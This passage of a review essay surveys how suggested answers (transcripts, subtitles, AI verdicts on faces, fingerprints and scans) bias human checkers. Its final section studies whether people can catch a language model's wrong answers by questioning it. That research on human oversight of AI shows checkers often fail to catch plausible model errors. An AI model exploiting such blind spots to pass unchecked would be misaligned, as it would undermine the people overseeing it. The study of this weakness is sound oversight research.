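Another approach is to vary when people see the text. Sohoglu and colleagues, whose listeners found degraded words clearer with matching text, did this to compare two explanations. The first is that knowing the word changes early processing of the sound. The second is that the listener processes the sound first and combines it with the text only when deciding how clear the word was.

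The test depends on echoic memory, a brief store of raw sound that lasts for about 200 to 300 milliseconds. If text works by changing how the brain processes the raw sound, it has to arrive before that store fades. If it works at the decision stage, a delay of a second or so shouldn't matter much, because people can remember a word for several seconds once they have processed it.

In the first experiment, text worked better when it appeared 800 milliseconds before the start of the word than 800 milliseconds after. A second experiment, with 14 listeners, tested eleven timings from 1.6 seconds before the start to 1.6 seconds after. The text worked equally well at every timing before the word. The effect began to decline when the text appeared more than about 120 milliseconds after the word started. Adding about 100 milliseconds for reading gives about 220 milliseconds, which is consistent with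 how long echoic memory lasts.

Sohoglu and colleagues therefore favour a change in early processing. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which matching text changed activity in the auditory cortex, and one in which frontal regions responded before auditory ones, as if information were travelling back down. The timing results could still fit the decision-stage account if people give less weight to information that arrives late. Sohoglu and colleagues reply that this tendency isn't reliable when people have as long as they like to respond, but they rely on a single study of a different kind of decision, so their reply doesn't fully rule out this explanation. The 120-millisecond figure also shifted with the quality of the speech, and they could only guess why. Still, the timing results are better evidence for a perceptual change than signal detection can provide.

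Listening to a clip before reading the suggested transcript does little to protect a checker from its influence. The transcript probably doesn't affect what they hear the first time, but checkers replay clips, and they hear every replay after reading the text.

A third experiment is closer to real checking. Nineteen people saw a written word, heard a degraded one and said whether the two were the same. Sometimes the words differed by a single consonant, as "pie" and "tie" do. In the two more degraded conditions, people called these near misses "same" more than half the time. Even in the clearest condition, where listeners in a pilot test identified about 68% of words without text, people called near misses "same" about half the time. They were much better at noticing when the written word was completely different.

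Listeners also rated how clear each word sounded. Near misses sounded clearer than complete mismatches but less clear than true matches. In the condition where Sohoglu and colleagues checked, this held even when listeners had answered "same". So the error still had some effect on how the word sounded, or perhaps on how certain the listener felt, and a yes-or-no approval doesn't record that.

Context can also make people worse at noticing that part of a word is missing. In a 1981 experiment that Sohoglu and colleagues describe, Arthur Samuel either replaced a speech sound with noise or added noise on top of it. Listeners had more trouble telling these apart in real words than in made-up ones, apparently because knowing the word filled in the missing sound. Norris's argument applies here too, so the drop in sensitivity doesn't prove that perception changed, but whatever the cause, listeners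 were less able to tell whether the sound was there.

### Whistles, backward songs and blurred pictures

Some demonstrations are vivid enough to suggest that hearing itself changes, not only the report. Sine-wave speech replaces a spoken sentence with a few whistling tones that follow its main frequencies. When Robert Remez and colleagues introduced it in 1981, most listeners who knew nothing about it heard electronic noises or science-fiction sounds, but many of those who knew to expect a sentence could write down the words. Once listeners know the sentence, they usually find it difficult to hear the tones as anything else.

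Here the expectation was true. Telling people that the sounds were speech, without suggesting any words, let them make out words that were really there. That is evidence that they understood the sounds better, whereas agreeing that they heard a suggested phrase would not be.

People can also hear words in reversed music that aren't there. In the early 1980s, some American preachers claimed that rock songs such as Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven" contained satanic messages that people could hear by playing the records backwards. In 1985, the psychologists John Vokey and Don Read found that listeners could not judge what reversed passages were about any better than chance. But when the researchers pointed out phrases that a passage happened to resemble, listeners readily heard them. Suddenly hearing the words feels much the same as it does with sine-wave speech, where the words are real,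 so the experience can't show whether the words are there.

A person's own early guesses can also slow recognition. *Object Recognition's Garden Path* describes a widely cited experiment by Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter (1964), in which people watched blurred pictures slowly come into focus. People took longer to recognise a picture if they had first seen it out of focus, and the delay grew with the amount of blur and the time they spent looking at the blurred version. Bruner and Potter thought that people had formed wrong guesses from the poor image and then struggled to give them up. Other experiments going back to the 1940s found similar delays.

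These viewers received no suggestion, so the result isn't priming in the sense used here. It does show that guessing before seeing any transcript also has risks, since a checker who guesses at a very unclear clip may hold on to that guess when the transcript is right. The experiment fits both explanations, because a wrong guess might change how the picture looks or just raise the amount of evidence people want before they abandon it.

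### Can beliefs change perception?

Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, make the best-known sceptical case. They counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported that beliefs, desires, emotions, language and the like affect what people see. They argue that none provides compelling evidence, because a few recurring errors can explain the results.

An eye defect that stretched everything El Greco saw could not explain the elongated figures in his paintings, because it would have stretched his view of the canvas too, and the two distortions would have cancelled out. Some people once suggested this explanation, and the error is now called the El Greco fallacy. Firestone and Scholl applied the same logic to a report that thinking about unethical actions makes a room look darker. In the original study, people rated the room's brightness with a number, but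 Firestone and Scholl had them choose a matching grey patch instead. If everything looked darker, the patches would look darker too, and the effect should disappear. The effect remained, so it can't have been a change in how the room looked.

Other reports seem to reflect judgment or a wish to give the expected answer. After throwing a heavy ball at a target, people estimate that the target is farther away. Researchers asked one group how far away the target looked and another how far away they felt it was, taking everything into account. Only the second group showed the effect. People wearing a heavy backpack estimate that a hill is steeper, but this effect disappeared when experimenters told them the backpack held monitoring equipment.

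These criticisms apply to at least some of the transcript experiments. A listener who knows the story of a murder case may infer that the speaker probably said "pact", even if the whisper sounds no different. A listener asked to find a phrase may feel that they are supposed to find it. A useful follow-up would borrow the ball-throwing study's method and ask one group what the recording sounded like and another what they think the speaker said.

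The criticisms apply less strongly to the print experiments. Clarity ratings could also reflect people's judgments or the answers they think are expected, but neither would explain why print stopped having an effect with white noise. Firestone and Scholl also accept that one sense can alter another, as when a single flash of light looks like two because two beeps accompany it. They count this as a reflex within perception because it happens quickly and involuntarily. A sceptic might say the same about print, since reading a word seems to bring its sound to mind automatically. On that view, a written transcript could change how speech sounds even if a belief about the speaker's guilt could not.

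Some replies published alongside the article argued that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will deliver, so knowledge is part of perception from the start. Others thought that perception and thought are too intertwined to separate in this way. Firestone and Scholl had already set aside the evidence of pathways from higher brain areas to lower ones. They say nobody disputes that these pathways exist, but most brain areas have several functions, so activity in a sensory area needn't be perception. The brain-imaging evidence about degraded speech is open to the same objection.

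Speech researchers have a parallel dispute about whether knowledge of words feeds back into the processing of individual sounds. Norris, McQueen and Cutler (2000), in *Merging information in speech recognition*, argue that it doesn't, and that listeners combine word knowledge with sound only when they make a decision. They say that models without feedback are simpler and can explain the data, and that feedback would not help people recognise words. They add that feedback could cause hallucinations, since a listener who mixes expectations into the sound can no longer hear what is there. Magnuson and colleagues (2024) reject all these arguments.

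The point about hallucination seems weaker for very poor recordings, because people do report hearing words that aren't there. Using expectations to fill gaps would help in ordinary conversation, where expectations are mostly right, but would fail in roughly this way when someone supplies a wrong transcript. The decision-stage account can also explain these reports, though.

Text shown before degraded speech probably changes how the speech sounds, at least when the two partly match. The evidence that background stories do this is much weaker, and inference may explain most of their effect. In real cases, a listener usually has both a transcript and a story, and probably couldn't say how much each contributed.

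### Sincere agreement with a wrong answer

True suggestions help people understand unclear speech, so not every effect of a transcript is an error. Tamati, Sevich and colleagues (2022), in *Lexical Effects on the Perceived Clarity of Noise-Vocoded Speech*, played degraded sentences to younger and older adults after showing them either matching or different text. Both age groups found the sentences clearer after matching text, and the effect was larger when the sound was worse. The benefit can also outlast the text. Sohoglu and colleagues cite research in which people learned to understand degraded speech faster when they knew what was being said. This is a real improvement in ability, and a detective with a mostly correct transcript may similarly get better at understanding a speaker's voice.

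Reading a transcript makes speech clearer even if the transcript is only nearly correct. If a recording becomes clearer after a checker reads the transcript, that is poor evidence that the transcript is right.

If the suggestion changes perception, the checker hears the suggested words and honestly reports hearing them. If it changes only judgment, the checker hears something unclear and honestly concludes that it matches the transcript. Some people may also say yes just to be cooperative, but the problem would remain if nobody did. Whether the suggestion changes perception or judgment, the checker reports a match they would not have reached from the recording alone, so anyone who treats that report as independent evidence is partly counting the transcript twice.

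Telling a checker to be stricter has the same limits under both explanations. In the "know" example, a listener strict enough to cancel the transcript's effect would go from 50 false alarms back to 31, and from 84 hits back to 69, but would still be no better at telling "know" from "no". The listener would also have to know how large the effect was, which they can't tell by listening again with the same words in mind.

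## Does the same happen when the suggestion comes from a machine?

A checker reads a machine's transcript as words on a page, just like a detective's, so there is no obvious reason for it to prime people less. But people may trust software more or less than they trust a detective, and software makes different kinds of errors. Machines also suggest matches for fingerprints and faces and point out possible tumours on scans, and studies of those tasks often have better controls than studies of machine transcripts.

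### Which transcript errors get through

The York result, in which only 40% of people corrected "Yeah I know" to "But yeah, no", is weak evidence. Harrington didn't tell the Lords committee how many people took part, and said only that many other errors also went uncorrected. But there are good reasons to think the phrase is typical of the errors checkers miss.

Roughly speaking, speech recognition software calculates the most probable sequence of words for a set of sounds, so its errors often sound like what the speaker said and read like ordinary English. Harrington gives the example of a speaker who broke off mid-word and said "He does a cooki- he does cooking now." The software wrote "He does a cookie. He is cooking now", which looks fine on the page even though nobody had mentioned a cookie. Other errors are easy to spot, such as "Touch wood with we alright" for "Touch wood we'll be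 alright".

In the Bradford and Leicester recordings that Harrington and colleagues analysed, the software's overall error rate was 10.3%. About 60% of the errors were wrong words, and the rest were missing or extra words. A third of the wrong words were of the first kind, changing the meaning but still making sense. That is about two in every hundred words, or roughly 15 in five minutes of speech at 150 words a minute. Nearly two thirds of these also sounded similar to the right word. Harrington and colleagues expect errors that sound right and make sense to be the hardest to spot, though they haven't tested this.

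Language models may make the problem worse when people use them to tidy up a transcript. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues that if the speech software writes "hypotension" for "hypertension", the language model will usually build a fluent sentence around the mistake without flagging it, so nothing alerts a reader who skims the result. The paper doesn't test this claim with an experiment, but it seems plausible.

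As a remedy, it proposes marking the words to which the speech software gave the lowest confidence scores. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) reports that highlighting words by confidence did not make people more efficient at correcting transcripts, and that they didn't find it helpful. Correct words had higher scores on the whole, but their scores overlapped so much with those of incorrect words that any cut-off either missed most of the errors or flagged many correct words.

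Correction is still worth doing. Earlier studies cited in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) found that people remove about 30% to 50% of the errors in machine transcripts. The improvement may be larger than these figures, because people tend to fix the errors that make the text hardest to understand. But that research is mostly about captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing readers, who have trouble with text that makes no sense. People who correct whatever is hard to follow will probably leave "Yeah I know" alone, because it is easy to understand.

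### Machine transcripts in police work

In January 2026, a police report in Heber City, Utah, stated that an officer had turned into a frog. *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing at the scene, and the software that drafted the report treated the film's dialogue as part of the encounter (Northeastern Global News, *AI turns bodycam footage into text. Can it keep the speakers straight?*, 2026). Anyone can reject that claim without replaying the recording. Eric Piza and Savannah Reid at Northeastern University found a more worrying problem when they tested transcription software on body-camera recordings. It got most of the words right but had trouble keeping track of who was speaking. A transcript that attributes one person's admission to another could have every word correct, and a checker listening only for wrong words might well pass it.

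Software does much worse on the kind of audio that leads to disputes in court. *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio* describes a test of eight commercial systems on 44 seconds of a band rehearsal, in which several people some distance from the recording phone talked over each other and the instruments. Some systems transcribed a clear recording without errors, but on the rehearsal the best system, OpenAI's Whisper, got about half of the speech right. When 40 human transcribers worked on a section of the same recording, the best 11 got between 50% and 62% right, so most of the 40 did no better than Whisper. The systems were from 2023, and current ones may do better.

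People and software may differ more in what they do when they can't make out the words. In *Transcription in noise*, Harrington had 135 people without specialist training transcribe short clips with different amounts of added noise. They got 84% of the words right with the least noise, 69% with a medium amount and 49% with the most. As the noise increased, the share of their errors that were omitted words rose from 57% to 73%. Software also leaves out a lot when the audio is bad, but it sometimes produces words with no basis in the recording. In one study that Harrington describes, software transcribed the sound of musical instruments as speech. In another, of a conversation in a noisy pub, software transcribed "dragon curry" as "drug coverage", which a detective working on a drugs case might not question.

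By September 2025, at least five police forces in England and Wales had started using automatic transcription. Detective Inspector Richard Kempshall described informal trials in the specialist crime units of London's Metropolitan Police at a hearing that month (Public Services Committee, *Police transcription*, 2025). A typist can take a day to transcribe half an hour of interview. The software was much faster but made more errors, and it sometimes added a third person who hadn't been there. Greater Manchester Police had recently looked at such software and decided against using it for transcripts, partly because it handled regional accents poorly.

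Elsewhere in the Metropolitan Police, officers can't rely on a machine transcript at trial, but they can use one to write the summary that prosecutors read before deciding whether to charge a suspect. A wrong phrase could therefore shape how the officer and the prosecutor understand an interview long before a typist produces the official version, which the same officer may later check. Kempshall, who has seen this kind of priming happen, told the committee that review often compounds errors, because once one person has heard something, everyone who reads it afterwards hears it too.

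Some transcripts may go unchecked. At an earlier hearing of the Public Services Committee, Kate Haworth, a linguist and former barrister, described a police force whose typists sent finished transcripts to officers with a note asking them to check. The officers thought they weren't allowed to change a transcript the typist had certified as accurate. These transcripts were typed by people, but a rule requiring someone to check a machine's output could easily fail in the same way.

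### Subtitles that made a suspect sound guilty

Kathy Carpenter called the emergency services after finding a friend's body in a closet, covered by a sheet. The prosecution's transcript of the call quoted her as saying "I saw blood on her forehead", which only someone who had looked under the sheet could have known. The defence showed that the word was "headboard". *Can You Trust What You Hear?* (Neil, Higham and Fox, 2020) examines how such an error affects people who read the wrong words while listening to the recording.

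The researchers filmed actors in two mock police interviews and added static to make the speech hard, but not impossible, to understand. Each interview contained five innocent sentences that would become incriminating if one word were misheard. For example, "I went to grab him" could be misheard as "I went to stab him". Eighty-four students watched the videos with no subtitles, accurate subtitles or incriminating ones. The researchers wrote the subtitles themselves, but speech recognition software makes the same type of error when it picks a similar-sounding word that fits the context.

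Afterwards, the people who had seen subtitles read that a legal technicality prevented a jury from seeing the subtitles, and that they should base all their answers on the audio. The researchers then asked them to recall the five words.

| | No subtitles | Accurate subtitles | Incriminating subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled the word the suspect said | 11% | 59% | 10% |
| Recalled the incriminating word | 4% | 6% | 54% |
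| Said "don't know" or left it blank | 56% | 19% | 16% |

The wrong subtitles mostly replaced "don't know" and hardly any correct answers, because people without subtitles seldom caught the real words. Similarly, the 50 students who listened to the Bain call stopped saying there were no words once they had something to read. This shift is dangerous in a jury trial, where a juror who confidently hears "stab" can do far more harm than one who doesn't know what was said.

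At the end, the researchers asked which answers involved a mismatch between the subtitles and the audio. The incriminating subtitles were wrong on every critical word, but people who saw them reported mismatches for 27% of those words. People who saw accurate subtitles reported mismatches for 20%. The difference could easily be chance, so people who saw the incriminating subtitles may have been unable to spot the errors at all.

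In a second experiment, 120 people watched a new video with muffled audio online. Without subtitles, 10% judged the suspect guilty. With incriminating subtitles and only the mild instruction to ignore them, 43% did. When a stronger warning after the video explained that transcribers mishear words and that these subtitles contained such mistakes, the figure was 47%. When the same warning came before the video, it was 33%, but with 30 people in each group the drop could be chance. The early warning seemed to reduce false memories among people who noticed some of the errors, so it may help those who can hear enough of the audio to use it.

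People answered after the video ended, so some may have remembered the subtitle rather than misheard the suspect. This distinction matters little for a juror's verdict. Subtitle errors that incriminate no one can still harm the speaker. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) reports that speech recognition errors lower people's ratings of both the speaker and the content.

### Ranked lists of fingerprints

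When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, a computer can search a database and return a ranked list of the most similar prints. An examiner then compares the candidates with the print from the scene and decides whether any match. The ranking is a weaker suggestion than a transcript, because it shows only that the first candidate scored highest, not that it is the right one.

Even so, the ranking affects experts. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, gave 23 fingerprint examiners 3,680 of these lists as part of their normal casework. Each list had 15 candidates, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. The researchers moved the matching print to different positions. When it was far down the list, examiners were more likely to miss it, either ruling it out or calling the comparison inconclusive.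 They were also more likely to declare a false match near the top, sometimes when the true match was further down the same list.

The setting makes this unusually strong evidence, since most studies of checkers use volunteers and artificial tasks. But the true match is usually near the top of the list, so it makes sense for an examiner to expect it there and give the lower candidates less attention. Moving the matches made that habit more harmful than it is in ordinary work. The false matches are harder to excuse, because a high rank is a reason to look at a print first but not to accept it.

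After the Madrid train bombings in 2004, the FBI searched its database for a fingerprint that Spanish police had found on a bag of detonators. The computer returned 20 candidates, and an FBI examiner wrongly matched the print to the fourth, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield. Two colleagues and a court-appointed independent expert agreed with the match. The FBI held Mayfield for two weeks, until Spanish police matched the print to someone else.

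*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (US Department of Justice, Office of the Inspector General, 2006) found that the two men's prints were unusually similar, and that searching a very large database had made such a coincidence more likely. It also found that the examiners reasoned backwards. Once they had seen real similarities, Mayfield's clear print led them to find further details in the blurred print from the bag that weren't there. Much the same happened with "Adelaide bank account", where a partial match in the sound led people to hear the whole phrase, but here the people affected were among the most experienced fingerprint examiners in the country.

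### Face matching with a computer's verdict in view

People find it surprisingly difficult to tell whether two photographs of unfamiliar faces show the same person. The task suits experiments because researchers know the right answer and can attach any suggestion to the photographs.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether the source of a suggestion matters. They asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. One group saw each pair labelled as the same person or different people, and were told that a computer had made the judgment. A second group saw the same labels but were told that a human had made the judgment, and a third group saw no labels.

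The volunteers trusted human judges less than computers, yet labels from either source moved their ratings equally, by about one step on the scale. This is the most direct evidence available on whether a machine's suggestion works like a person's, at least for faces. It is also evidence against a simple account of automation bias, in which people follow a machine because it is a machine. The labels changed response bias but not sensitivity. As with the printed words shown during noise, this result can't settle whether the faces themselves looked more alike.

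An accurate system can improve people's decisions despite this. In *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) ran five experiments in which people saw the verdict of a simulated system that was more than 90% accurate. People did clearly better with the system than without it, but worse than the system would have done alone, because they overruled many of its correct verdicts and failed to correct many of its errors.

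The labels in Howard's study didn't improve sensitivity and the verdicts in this one did, but a simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose someone judges 84% of face pairs correctly without help (a d′ of 2 with no response bias). A system that is right 95% of the time now labels each pair, and each label shifts the person's cut-off by half a standard deviation in favor of the label's answer. Assume also that the pairs the system gets wrong are of ordinary difficulty.

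| | No label | Label is right | Label is wrong | All pairs with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person judges correctly | 84% | 93% | 69% | 92% |

The person is no better at comparing faces than before. Their overall accuracy rises, because the shift is usually in the right direction, but stays below the system's 95%. They also miss 31% of the system's errors, up from 16%, which the overall figure doesn't show.

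In one experiment, Carragher and Hancock had the system make errors only on the easiest pairs, which more than 89% of people had judged correctly without help. Participants still often failed to correct these errors. The photographs weren't ambiguous the way a whispered recording is, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain why people missed them.

People differ considerably in how they use such a system. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams performing one-to-one face matching tasks*, tested 160 people with and without a system that was 95% accurate. Those who trusted automation more gained more from it, as one would expect when the system is better than they are. On average, people using the system were again less accurate than the system alone, but a few scored 100%. They accepted every correct verdict and rejected every wrong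 one, so seeing a suggestion doesn't make good checking impossible. It would be useful to know whether they could do it again or were just lucky.

Searching a database is harder for people than comparing a single pair because, as with fingerprints, the software in effect selects the candidates most likely to fool them. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a system that screens passport applications for fraud by returning the most similar faces from a large collection of passport photographs. For adult faces, people made errors more than half the time. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points.

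### Wrong suggestions about scans

Radiologists train for years to read scans and have far more at stake than volunteers in a face-matching study. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment on how they respond to wrong AI suggestions. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the researchers had chosen but attributed to an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

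| | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong but hardly at all when it was right. Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion right. But the radiologists never graded the mammograms without a suggestion, so we don't know how many of the errors they would have made anyway. Neighbouring grades are also easy to confuse, and a wrong grade doesn't always change what happens to the patient.

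Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) compared radiologists' decisions with and without AI results in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up scan for possible lung cancer. They had no AI results the first time, but in later sessions they saw results that the researchers had made wrong for 12 of the X-rays. Among those 12, the radiologists missed 2.7% of the abnormal X-rays without the AI and 33% when the AI labeled them normal. They recommended unnecessary follow-ups for 51% of the normal X-rays without the AI and 86% when the AI labeled them abnormal.

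These are the two quantities needed to judge independence, *q*(cold) and *q*(seen), for the same radiologists and images. The suggestion accounts for nearly all of the 33% on the missed abnormalities, and for about 35 of the 86 percentage points on the false alarms, where the X-rays were evidently difficult to begin with. The sample is tiny, since only four of the 12 wrong results were missed abnormalities, but the gap is very wide.

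The radiologists did a little better in two of the variations. When the AI result came with a box around the suspicious area, they missed 21% of the abnormal X-rays instead of 33%. When they believed the AI's result would not stay in the patient's file, they ordered slightly fewer unnecessary scans. Since the file can't affect what an X-ray looks like, some of their agreement with the AI seems to have been defensive, perhaps because it would be awkward to explain later why they had overruled a correct warning.

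Radiologists don't always defer too much, though. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) compared how radiologists used AI predictions with how an ideal reasoner would use the same information. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same image. This second mistake makes a person too confident whenever the two agree.

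### What happens in real screening programmes

If wrong suggestions do this much harm, one might expect AI to make breast screening worse. The large trials show the opposite.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software used a risk score to assign each mammogram to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk ones. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. False alarms were about equally common in both groups, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

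Radiologists could detect more cancers overall and still overlook some because of a low risk score. The overlooked cancers should tend to show up as interval cancers, found when women notice symptoms before their next screening. Gommers and colleagues (2026) counted these in a follow-up of the same trial and found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but it is no sign of harm. These results are better evidence than any laboratory study can provide about whether AI-supported screening as a whole is safe.

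An even larger German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 463,094 women in routine screening. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they didn't, without calling more women back. The radiologists chose when to use AI, so this comparison is weaker than the Swedish one, although the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups.

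The German software also warned radiologists when they had judged a mammogram normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious. They saw the warning only after making their own reading. They accepted only about a quarter of these warnings, so they were not simply approving the AI's suggestions. The accepted warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

The trials and the experiments don't conflict. In the experiments on mammograms and X-rays, the researchers deliberately made many of the suggestions wrong. A good screening system is wrong much less often, so the cancers it helps radiologists find can easily outnumber the ones it leads them to miss. The trials measured this net effect. A hospital that relies on radiologists to catch the system's errors needs to know what happens when the system is wrong, which is what the experiments measured.

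One reader study suggests how the help and the harm may be connected. Gommers and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography*, tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms with and without AI. With AI, the radiologists were more accurate, looked at a smaller part of the breast, and spent longer on the areas that contained a tumour. Searching this way is efficient when the AI has marked the right place, but if it has marked the wrong place or nothing, the radiologist is less likely to find the tumour.

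### Unclear evidence, plausible errors and expertise

A suggestion has more influence when the evidence is unclear, as with Giroux's degraded recordings and the wrong subtitles. But people also left errors uncorrected on face pairs that were easy to judge, probably because they didn't look closely enough or deferred to the answer they had been given. Making them check the faces properly might help, but replaying a very bad recording may only make the wrong words more convincing.

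In every domain, the plausibility of an error seems to affect whether people catch it. People easily reject an absurd claim, such as that a police officer turned into a frog. But machines that search or predict tend to make plausible errors, because they optimise for something close to plausibility. Speech recognition software looks for likely words that fit the sounds. A fingerprint or face search returns the candidates that look most like the original, and it will find closer look-alikes as the database grows. As these systems improve, the obvious mistakes should disappear first, and those that remain may be the ones people are worst at catching. This is a guess, since none of these studies followed a system as it improved.

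The evidence on expertise is mixed. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong grades better than beginners, and specialist facial examiners did better than students. But passport officers did no better than students, linguistically trained listeners were as susceptible as anyone to a wrong transcript, and four fingerprint experts agreed on the wrong man. In the largest study, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), Yu, Moehring and colleagues examined 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays for 15 kinds of finding. Years of experience, specialisation and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict whom AI would help or harm. Wrong AI predictions made radiologists perform worse overall. This study probably deserves more weight than the mammogram experiment, which had only 27 radiologists, though the tasks were different.

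Part of the disagreement may come from not separating two ways that expertise can protect someone. An expert might be less influenced by a suggestion, or might be influenced just as much but start from a better reading of the evidence. In the face-matching calculation, a person with a d′ of 3 instead of 2 misjudges 7% of the pairs without labels. If a wrong label shifts their cut-off by the same half a standard deviation, they misjudge 16%. That is about half the less skilled person's 31%, but the wrong label has still more than doubled the expert's errors, and an expert who knows only that they are good at the task has no way to notice the increase.

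## Does a suggested answer sway people who check reasoning, facts or code?

Experiments with recordings and scans can't show how people check a written argument. A listener with a bad recording has little to go on except the sound, while someone checking a legal answer or a computer program can reread it, look up the facts, work through the steps and ask questions. A wrong suggestion might therefore have much less influence on the checker. But the checker has to decide what to look up and when to stop, and the suggested answer could affect both decisions.

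Agreement is also harder to interpret when an answer comes with reasons. Suppose someone thinks a contract is valid, reads a model's answer that it is void, and changes their mind. The answer may have persuaded them by citing a rule they didn't know. They may have decided that the model knows more about contracts than they do, which is often sensible. Or the answer may have primed them to look for a defect, so that an ordinary clause looked like one when they reread the contract.

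An experiment can partly separate these explanations in three ways. It can use an adviser that defends the right one of two answers only half the time, so that a checker gains nothing by deferring to it. It can show an answer without reasons, which rules out persuasion by argument. It can also compare checkers with people who examined the same evidence without a suggestion, which shows whether the suggestion changed the checkers' conclusions. Few studies do more than one of these.

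### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on people who know a model's answer while they evaluate it. In the first, 192 people recruited online answered four hard questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. People first gave their own guess as a probability, then questioned a language model for as long as they liked and answered again. They couldn't search the web. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that its direct answer was right on three of the four.

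People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the model. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had copied its answers. The probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81.

That is a large shift, but sensible deference could explain most of it. Someone who gives the model's answer a 53% chance, and then learns only that the model picks the right answer three times out of four, should triple their odds:

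(0.53 / 0.47) × (0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 3.4, which is a probability of about 0.77.

This assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the person's, and the participants knew only that the model was right "most of the time". Still, the average shift is weak evidence of priming.

On average, people multiplied their odds on the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong, so they could partly tell the difference. But on the 192 questions where the model's direct answer was wrong, people ended up with the right answer on only 72 (38%), which is worse than flipping a coin. They may have been undecided on some of the others, since a final answer of exactly 50% counted as wrong.

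In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from what it told them. Those people did check the model's work, but their method depends on the model being inconsistent.

Half of the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before the conversation. The model's answer swayed them less, multiplying their odds of choosing it by about 2.9 instead of 5.0. When the model was wrong, they were right more often than the other participants, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. Overall accuracy was 73% with the two arguments and 69% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

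Both groups had the same information about the model's accuracy, so some of a suggested answer's usual influence may come from reading an argument for only one side. But people might also defer to the model less because watching it argue for both answers makes them trust it less.

### Twenty minutes of research

The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to work through 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave a probability before seeing the model's answer, another after reading the answer and its explanation, and a third after about 20 minutes of web research without AI tools. The model was again right 75% of the time.

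After their research, people were even more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. This also happened in a later wave of participants who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the further rise to confirmation bias, and suggest that people became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it. For example, a wrong legal answer might state a rule correctly and then misapply it. Someone who looks up the rule sees that it is correct, and trusts the rest. Deference doesn't explain the rise well. When the freelancers gave their second probability, they already knew that the model was usually right, so the further rise must have come from what they found or how they read it.

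Another possibility is that the web misleads people on some of these questions, whether or not they have seen a model's answer. Testing this would require a group that researched the questions without seeing the model's answers. The researchers recruited ten such people, who averaged 73%, almost the same as everyone else. The group was very small and not randomly assigned, so the comparison is only suggestive.

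Two of the ten people who did not see the model's answers scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who did. Two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of the 106. The scores of people who saw the answers clustered around 74%, close to the model's own 75%. Seeing the answers may have raised the scores of weak researchers and lowered those of strong ones. If so, the two groups made different errors despite their equal averages, as did the two invented listeners who were each right on 900 clips.

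Half of the freelancers also received research questions the model generated to help them check its answer. The questions didn't help, and in the first wave the people who received them did slightly worse. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

### Does cross-examining a model work?

In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to an unreliable model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman's team suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues gave participants in their first experiment guidelines recommending the same tactics, but those participants did worse than the model.

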